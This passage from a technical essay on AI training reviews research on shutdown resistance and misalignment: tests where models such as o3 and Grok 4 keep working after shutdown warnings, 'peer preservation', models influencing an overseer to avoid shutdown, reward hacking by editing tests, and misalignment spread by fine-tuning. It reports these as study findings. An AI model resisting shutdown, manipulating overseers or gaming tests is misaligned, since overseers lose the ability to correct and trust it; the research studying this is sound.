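One reply is that this reassurance is unusually weak for language models. A robot in a grid has no concept of a reward function, but a model trained on text about reinforcement learning does, so further training can strengthen that concept directly. The o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues tested fit this reply, since they became more responsive to their beliefs about the grader as training went on. Another reply is that if training covered enough different tasks, a policy aiming at reward would outscore one with a cruder goal, and developers tend to keep the versions that score best.

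These replies seem strong enough to show that reward-seeking is a real possibility, but not that it is the default. Turner's argument also doesn't undermine the results about interruptions. The warehouse robot learned to stay indoors without wanting reward or knowing about a button, and a language model could learn to avoid interruptions in the same way.

### Shutdown tests on finished models

Several groups have tested how finished language models respond when someone tries to shut them down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive to date. Schlatter's team asked thirteen models to solve a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. The team counted the model as resisting if it still answered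 later problems.

The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction took priority over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) examined a similar set-up, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to submit its answers at the end, so a shutdown in the middle prevented it from finishing the task. The table shows how often it complied at once, over 1,000 episodes for each version:

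| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance notice that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes precedence over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The researchers counted every action other than compliance as non-compliance, including an attempt to submit answers early, so the model did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the 93% of episodes where it failed to comply. With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their episodes. Google DeepMind concluded that the models were unsure which instruction mattered more, and that the set-up gives little evidence of a drive to survive. In a third of the non-compliant episodes under the original instructions, Gemini's reasoning included the possibility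 that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

Commenters on the analysis disagreed about what it shows. One argued that a model that resists shutdown to finish its task is doing what theorists predicted, since almost any goal is easier to reach if the agent keeps running. Clear instructions may override that reasoning without removing it. Another replied that protecting one task differs from a general tendency to stay on, and that the experiment gives no evidence of such a tendency. The experiment can't settle this, because in every version where the model resisted, staying on also helped it finish the task.

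In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) addressed another source of ambiguity, which is that an agent that reads "stop now" in the middle of a task can't be sure who wrote it. They gave the agent a tool for checking whether the request carried the operator's signature. They then inserted six kinds of shutdown request at various points into records of agents at work, drawn from SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real conversations between developers and coding agents). Seven models produced 63,000 responses in all.

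Non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. In an earlier, smaller set of runs without the signature check, it was usually much higher. The researchers also hid false shutdown requests in files that the agent had to read, where the right response was to carry on:

| Model | SWE-bench, with / without check | Terminal-Bench, with / without check | Stopped for a false request |
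|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% / 8.7% | 11.7% / 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% / 16.0% | 8.5% / 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% / 11.0% | 3.9% / 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% / 6.7% | 1.1% / 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.4% / 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% / 0.3% | 0.3% / 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% / 3.7% | 0.0% / 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

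Fable 5's results show why a single compliance rate is not very informative. Without the check, it ignored 23% of the requests on Terminal-Bench, but it also ignored all but one of the false requests. With the check, it complied every time on that benchmark. Much of the apparent resistance in such a model is probably caution about who is making the request.

Doubt about authority doesn't explain all the non-compliance, since 61% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the tool had confirmed the signature. In about a quarter of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. Some models also treated a warning about their token budget as a reason to finish quickly. This fits the Google DeepMind finding that models resist when shutdown conflicts with the task, but a model's stated reason may not be the real one.

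The test covers only whether an agent complies with a request it has received, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would score perfectly. All the goals came from the prompt, so the results don't show how a model would behave if its goal came from training.

Tests may also understate the problem if models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Two other language models estimated the probability that each transcript was an evaluation. For the two benchmarks, their average estimates were above 0.9 even before the shutdown request. For SWE-chat, the average was 0.43 before the request and 0.79 after it, about the same as for real deployment transcripts.

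The other 2026 studies that Biyani and colleagues cite include tests of scheming, self-preservation bias and "peer preservation", in which models act to protect other models from shutdown. Fortune (2026) reports that peer preservation increased when the models knew that other models were present. One suggested explanation is that models learned the human reluctance to harm others from human writing. If so, the behaviour comes from pretraining, and no one could have predicted it from which policy generated the reinforcement data. However, a reward for finishing group tasks could have a similar effect.

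None of these tests can trace a model's behaviour to its learning rule. Developers haven't published enough about the leading models' training to show which algorithms they used, how stale the data were, or whether the data contained interrupted rollouts and how the trainer scored them. A 90% rate could come from the pretraining text, from rewards for finishing tasks, from interruptions that lowered the reward, or from an unclear prompt.

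An informative experiment would measure one pretrained model's response to shutdown requests before any reinforcement learning. It would then train several copies on the same tasks, varying whether rollouts are interrupted, whether the data is fresh or stale, and how the trainer handles interrupted rollouts. If the copies trained with interruptions resisted shutdown more, and the difference depended on how the trainer scored the interrupted rollouts, that would be evidence for the mechanism the formulas predict.

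### Rewarding neutrality about shutdown

Another approach is to train the desired attitude to shutdown directly. The agent should have no preference about how long it runs, but should do as well as it can in whatever time it gets. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, proposed a reward function for this and tested it on simple agents in a grid. They define having no preference between a short and a long episode as sometimes choosing one and sometimes the other.

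In a typical grid, the agent can collect a coin worth 2 before it shuts down, or press a button that delays the shutdown and collect one worth 4. An ordinary reward trains it to press the button every time. Thornley and colleagues instead place the agent in the same grid many times and reduce its reward for choosing a length it has already chosen often. The method is called DReST (discounted reward for same-length trajectories). In round i, a coin of value c earns

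```
reward = λ^( a − (i−1)/k ) · c/m
```

Here a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most it could have collected in an episode of this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m gives the best short episode and the best long one the same starting reward of 1.

Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two rounds and two lengths, and the agent always takes the best coin for its chosen length. It earns 1 in the first round. In the second, it earns 0.95 for repeating the length and 1.05 for switching. An agent that always presses the button collects 1.95, while one that chooses at random collects 2.00 on average. Alternating would earn 2.05, but the agent can't remember its earlier choices, so random choice is its best option. Thornley and colleagues proved that with more than one round, any policy that maximises this reward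 chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible within each.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether this works with neural networks in grids they haven't seen before. They measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses equally between two. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose:

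| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on written descriptions of such grids, using a variant of REINFORCE. With an ordinary reward, the model chose the long episode in all 1,000 test cases. With DReST, it chose the best long option 436 times and the best short one 564 times. PPO, A2C and REINFORCE all learn from executed actions, and the analysis of interrupted rollouts predicts they will avoid a shutdown that reduces their reward. DReST keeps that part of the learning rule but changes how much reward they lose when shut down.

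A further test gave the language model a chance to influence a human overseer to reduce the risk of shutdown. Influencing the overseer raised the expected reward, but leaving the overseer alone gave a better result for each episode length. The model trained with an ordinary reward influenced the overseer in 91 of 100 cases, and the DReST model did so in 47. A neutral agent should never do so. A model that had learned to choose at random between the two options would influence the overseer about half the time, so the DReST model's rate alone can't show that it learned neutrality.

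Thorstad objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem reduce performance too much. The higher usefulness scores don't answer this objection, because they don't count the coins an agent gives up by choosing short episodes. In the grid with coins worth 2 and 4, a perfectly useful and neutral agent collects 3 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 4. Cullen and colleagues expect neutral agents to be more useful than this in realistic settings, where an agent rarely chooses outright how long it runs and would treat the risk of shutdown as something it can't change, but they leave testing this to future work.

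DReST also makes old data harder to reuse, because the reward in each round depends on the lengths the agent chose in earlier rounds. If a trainer stored a single round and replayed it among new ones, the stored reward would reflect choices from a different series. The trainer would have to store the whole series or recompute the round's reward for the new series.

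## Where the source of training data does affect safety

A language model can lose a safe behaviour even if training never rewards it for misbehaving. For example, training on mathematics might make it worse at refusing dangerous requests. Whether this happens depends a good deal on who wrote the training text. This is separate from whether the model learns to treat interruptions as something to avoid, which depends on the learning target.

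### Why outside text changes a model more

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model a prompt and a finished answer, usually written by a person or a stronger model, and raises the probability of every token in that answer. It uses no importance weights and treats every answer in the data as a good one.

In the earlier example with two actions, a parameter h set the probability p of one action. A demonstration of that action moves h by an amount proportional to 1 − p. A policy gradient moves it, on average, by an amount proportional to p(1 − p) times the difference in reward, because the model has to sample the action first. If p is 0.001 and the difference in reward is 1, the demonstration has about 1,000 times the effect. SFT therefore makes its largest changes on the text that the model is least likely to produce.

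Many tasks also have several right answers, and the two methods pick different ones. Suppose a model gives right answer A half the time, right answer B 10% of the time and wrong answer C 40% of the time. The last column shows the KL divergence of each new policy from the starting one:

| Policy | A | B | C | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0 |
| Closest policy that is always right | 83% | 17% | 0% | 0.51 |
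| Policy gradient, at 99% accuracy | 96% | 3% | 1% | 0.55 |
| SFT on demonstrations of B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.30 |

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that with rewards of 0 and 1, a policy gradient converges to the closest policy, shown in the second row. The proof assumes that each round of training fits the reweighted answers almost exactly. In the third row, training takes small gradient steps with one parameter per answer, and the more common right answer replaces the rarer one. The resulting policy is still far closer to the starting policy than the one produced by SFT on demonstrations of B. If the demonstrator had preferred A, though, SFT would have reached a divergence of only 0.69.

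### How much models forget

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities during new training. Shenfeld and colleagues measured it by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use with SFT and with reinforcement learning, trying dozens of settings for each method. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT answers came from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with no penalty for diverging from the reference model. GRPO left scores on six unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged while accuracy on the new task rose. SFT lowered those scores, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

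GRPO differs from SFT in two ways that could explain this. It trains on the model's own answers, and it learns from wrong answers as well as correct ones. To separate these differences, the team ran a version of REINFORCE that learned only from the model's own correct answers, and it behaved like GRPO. A method that learned from other models' correct and wrong answers behaved like SFT.

Across methods, forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task. A curve based on that divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. For the classifier, the correct labels closest to the network's original predictions could also be computed. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so reinforcement learning's advantage comes from how close the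 training answers are to the model's original predictions, not from the reward.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with larger models. Their SFT answers came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement:

| Model and trained task | Gain, SFT / GRPO | Loss elsewhere, SFT / GRPO |
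|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 / 18.4 | 27.8 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 / 14.6 | 38.5 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzle | 25.5 / 60.4 | 36.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 / 17.0 | 5.6 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 / 8.4 | 14.6 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzle | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

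Removing GRPO's penalty for diverging from the reference model made little difference, except for instruction-tuned Llama models. Plain REINFORCE learned less than GRPO but forgot little. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting under SFT, but the model then never improved as much on the new task as it did with the higher rate.

The training text doesn't have to come from the very latest version of the model. The model forgot a great deal when the team sampled answers once from the initial model and trained on the correct ones for two epochs, but it forgot little or nothing when the team sampled new answers at the start of every epoch. Asynchronous GRPO, whose data are often only a few updates old, should therefore keep most of the benefit, although neither team tested it.

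KL divergence was less strongly correlated with losses on other tasks here (0.52). In one case, Llama-3.2-1B moved further from its starting point when it trained on the larger model's answers than on its own initial answers (48.4 against 39.3), yet lost less on other tasks (28.9 points against 34.6). Divergence on the new task is a useful warning sign of these losses but doesn't fully explain them.

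No one could have predicted forgetting from the tabular results, because correcting one entry of a Q-table leaves the others unchanged. Forgetting can happen only in a learner with shared parameters, where an update for one input can also change the outputs for others.

### Whether refusals survive

Two of the tests averaged in the table's losses measure safety, but Chen and colleagues don't report them separately. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) measured safety directly in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* by giving models five sets of harmful prompts before and after training on mathematics or code. Reinforcement learning lowered the share of harmful answers by 3 percentage points on average, while SFT raised it by almost 25.

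The averages flatter reinforcement learning somewhat. These are the shares of harmful answers on BeaverTails, the largest of the five sets:

| Starting model | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | 15.7% | 27.5%, 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3% | 14.9%, 17.1% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.6% | 52.6%, 38.0% | not tested |

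The large improvements came from a mathematics model that rarely refused requests to begin with. The three runs that started from an instruction-tuned model all got slightly worse on this set, though the 32B model changed little on the other four. Other teams had trained the two public SFT models on different data, so the source of the text isn't the only difference. Still, both started from the same 32B model as the reinforcement learning run and ended up clearly worse.

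Cho and colleagues also derived when refusals should survive. At the penalised optimum, training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that depends on its reward. If safe and unsafe responses succeed equally often, training scales both by the same factor and the unsafe share does not change. If 5% of responses are unsafe and always succeed, while the safe ones succeed half the time, a policy that keeps only the successes is unsafe in 5 / (5 + 47.5) = 9.5% of cases. Editing the tests is an example of unsafe behaviour that succeeds more often than honest work.

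The derivation treats each prompt separately, so it does not cover how training on one prompt affects the answers to others. Training on mathematics problems applies neither the reward nor the penalty to a request for a bomb recipe, but it can still change the model's answer to that request, because the model uses the same parameters for both.

More recent experiments test whether deliberate safety training also works better on the model's own text. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities. On-policy distillation has the teacher score text the student wrote, while off-policy distillation uses text the teacher wrote. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) distilled a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher with safety built into its pretraining, then fine-tuned the students on school mathematics. Afterwards, attacks on the on-policy students were only slightly more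 successful than before, while the off-policy students could end up less robust than a model with ordinary safety training.

### Writing under one prompt and learning under another

The trainer can also change the prompt and leave the author the same. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training data that asks for the bad behaviour. For a set of insecure programs, it works like this:

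1. The trainer puts an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every example.
2. The model trains on the examples with the instruction in place.
3. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

The instruction gives the model a reason to write insecure code, so training doesn't have to turn it into an assistant that writes such code unasked. In reinforcement learning, the model also writes its rollouts under the instruction, which keeps the data on-policy. Jose and Stastny's permissive prompt worked this way and kept misalignment from rising.

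Inoculated models can still show the behaviour, however. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that a model inoculated against insecure code became misaligned again when told "You are evil", and to some degree when told that it writes insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that even harmless instructions could bring the behaviour back, such as one to be a direct and honest assistant. In another of its experiments, a model trained on data that gave it the persona of Adolf Hitler identified itself as Hitler in 31% of answers to a question in the format of the training data. Models from most of the inoculated training runs almost never did so unless the inoculation prompt was present, in which case they did so nearly every time.

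Dubiński and colleagues then tested whether the author of the text matters here. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B each wrote obviously wrong answers to the same 6,000 trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. The team trained GPT-4.1 on one set or the other, with the prompt in place, and asked it unrelated questions:

| Prompt during the test | Trained on its own answers | Trained on Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|
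| The inoculation prompt | 11.6% misaligned | 21.6% misaligned |
| A harmless or opposite variant | None observed | Some |

A model would already write its own answers under that prompt, so training on them has less to change. In a similar test, this training also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. This method reduces the side effect in some models but can't be relied on to remove it.

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025) proposes recontextualization, which changes the prompt between sampling and updating. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and the grader scores them as usual. The trainer then swaps in a prompt that permits misbehaviour and updates the model as if it had written the answers under that prompt. The aim is to train the model to behave well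 even when its instructions would let it cheat.

Sampling under a prompt that discourages hacking and training under one that permits it makes the data off-policy, even if the model's weights haven't changed in between, as in the earlier example with a hint. Suppose the model hacks 5% of the time under the discouraging prompt and 40% under the permissive one. The importance weight of a hack is 0.40 / 0.05 = 8, and that of an honest answer is 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63. Applying these importance weights would restore hacks to an effective 40% of the batch and undo the method, so the trainer has to omit the weights.

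Without the weights, the earlier result for uncorrected REINFORCE applies. If a hack earns 1 and an honest answer earns 0.5 on average, one batch moves the hack rate under the permissive prompt from 40% towards

0.05 × 1 / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 9.5%

Ordinary training with fresh samples would move the hack rate towards 100%. But hacks still receive higher rewards, and the odds of a hack are now double those under the discouraging prompt. If that increase carried over fully to the discouraging prompt, the next batch would contain 9.5% hacks and the rate would move towards 17%. How long the method keeps working therefore depends on how separate the model keeps the two prompts.

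Azarbal and colleagues report that the method kept models from learning to write special cases for faulty tests, lie to users or flatter them, without any improvement to the reward. The calculation suggests that the method could slow legitimate learning, because without the weights the update no longer follows the gradient of the expected reward. It also suggests that a model that learns to give the same answer whatever its prompt permits may become worse at following instructions in general.

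The extra prompt can go to the grader instead, which keeps the data on-policy. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Erichson and Dong, 2026), a model wrote its own answers, and a frozen copy of it, given additional safety instructions, scored every token. This balanced safety and reasoning better than training on fixed answers from the copy or from another model. The advantage was largest for small models, at 8.85 points for one with 1.5 billion parameters.

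None of these methods would be useful for a tabular learner. Each prompt is a separate state in the table, so what the learner learns under a permissive prompt doesn't change the entries for the ordinary prompt.

### Misbehaviour from demonstrations and from rewards

A model can learn to cheat by copying examples or by discovering that cheating earns reward. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) studied copying by using SFT to train GPT-4.1 and three other models on over a thousand examples of harmless cheating on small tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The models then exploited graders in new settings. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in unrelated ways, such as trying to evade shutdown.

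The mechanism in the warehouse can't explain this evasion, because the training contained no interruptions and no rewards. More likely, the pretrained model associates cheating with a certain kind of character, and the examples strengthened that character as a whole. The same explanation fits the models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code in 2025, which went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice.

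The length of training also matters. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that this broad misalignment appears late, after the model has nearly finished learning the narrow task. Stopping early removed it and kept 93% of the task performance on average. Mixing in good examples is less reliable. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on data that was 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversations, it gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. But when they asked for the answer as a Python string, 25% were misaligned.

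Experiments so far don't show that cheating a model discovers through reward does less damage than cheating it learns from demonstrations, even though training on its own rollouts changes a model less. The reward-hacking studies at Anthropic and with open models used different models, hacks and tests from the SFT studies. A fair comparison would collect the hacks that one copy of a model discovers through reward and train another copy on them as demonstrations. Shenfeld and colleagues made a similar comparison for forgetting, and found that SFT on the output of a model trained by reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning itself. If misalignment works the same way, the content of the text matters more than whether the model learned it from reward or from demonstrations.

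Training a model on its own text does not protect it from a bad scorer. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a misaligned teacher scored tokens that the student had written. The student became misaligned, more than with SFT on the teacher's seemingly harmless text and about as much as with off-policy distillation.

*Bait* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with a harmful reward destroys a model's safety training more thoroughly than SFT on harmful answers, while preserving its capabilities. It cites four concurrent papers with the same finding. In this case, limited forgetting helps the attacker, who gets a model that no longer refuses and is still competent enough to be dangerous.

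The tabular theory is misleading here. A Q-learner can learn to drive well from a terrible driver's records if they include the rewards, because it learns the best action from each state regardless of who produced the data. SFT trains a model to imitate the data, without rewards to show which actions were bad. A language model may also infer from those actions what kind of assistant it is supposed to be.

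### Behaviours the model never samples

Training a model on its own text keeps its behavior close to what it was, but also limits it to behavior it already shows at least occasionally. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the small changes to this limit, since training can only reweight outputs to which the model gives a non-negligible probability.

On-policy training can keep bad behaviour out of the training data. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) contrasts GRPO with the method of an earlier study, which sampled 160 conversations at a time, one per prompt, and trained on the ten best and the ten worst. Even an unlikely harmful strategy could enter the training data if it scored well. GRPO compares a few answers to the same prompt, five in the new experiments. The paper argues that the model can therefore reinforce only what it consistently produces,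 and that its safety training acts as a filter on exploration.

The filter probably lets more through than that. Each run had 300 steps, with two prompts per step and five rollouts per prompt, or 3,000 rollouts in all. A strategy with a 1% chance of appearing in each rollout would appear about 30 times, and would get an advantage of 2 whenever it was the only success in its group. A strategy with a 0.01% chance would most likely never appear. Safety training therefore has to make a behaviour very rare to keep it from appearing during GRPO, and even rarer if the run is longer.

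The same limit applies to good behaviour. If a coding agent never asks before it deletes a file, a reward for asking has nothing to reinforce, whatever the learning target. The same is true of any behaviour that a model is capable of but withholds during training. Someone then has to supply the behaviour through demonstrations, a hint in the prompt or a stronger model. Instruction following may be an example, since SFT on a larger model's answers improved it by about 7 points more than GRPO did, though performance on everything else fell.

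This is the only effect that the tabular proofs account for, since they require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. A language model needs demonstrations in place of that exploration, but it may not need many. In the earlier calculation of how slowly rare behaviours spread, raising the starting probability from 0.01% to 1% cut the number of updates by about 99%. After a short phase of SFT, the model can learn the rest from its own samples, with less risk to its other behaviour.
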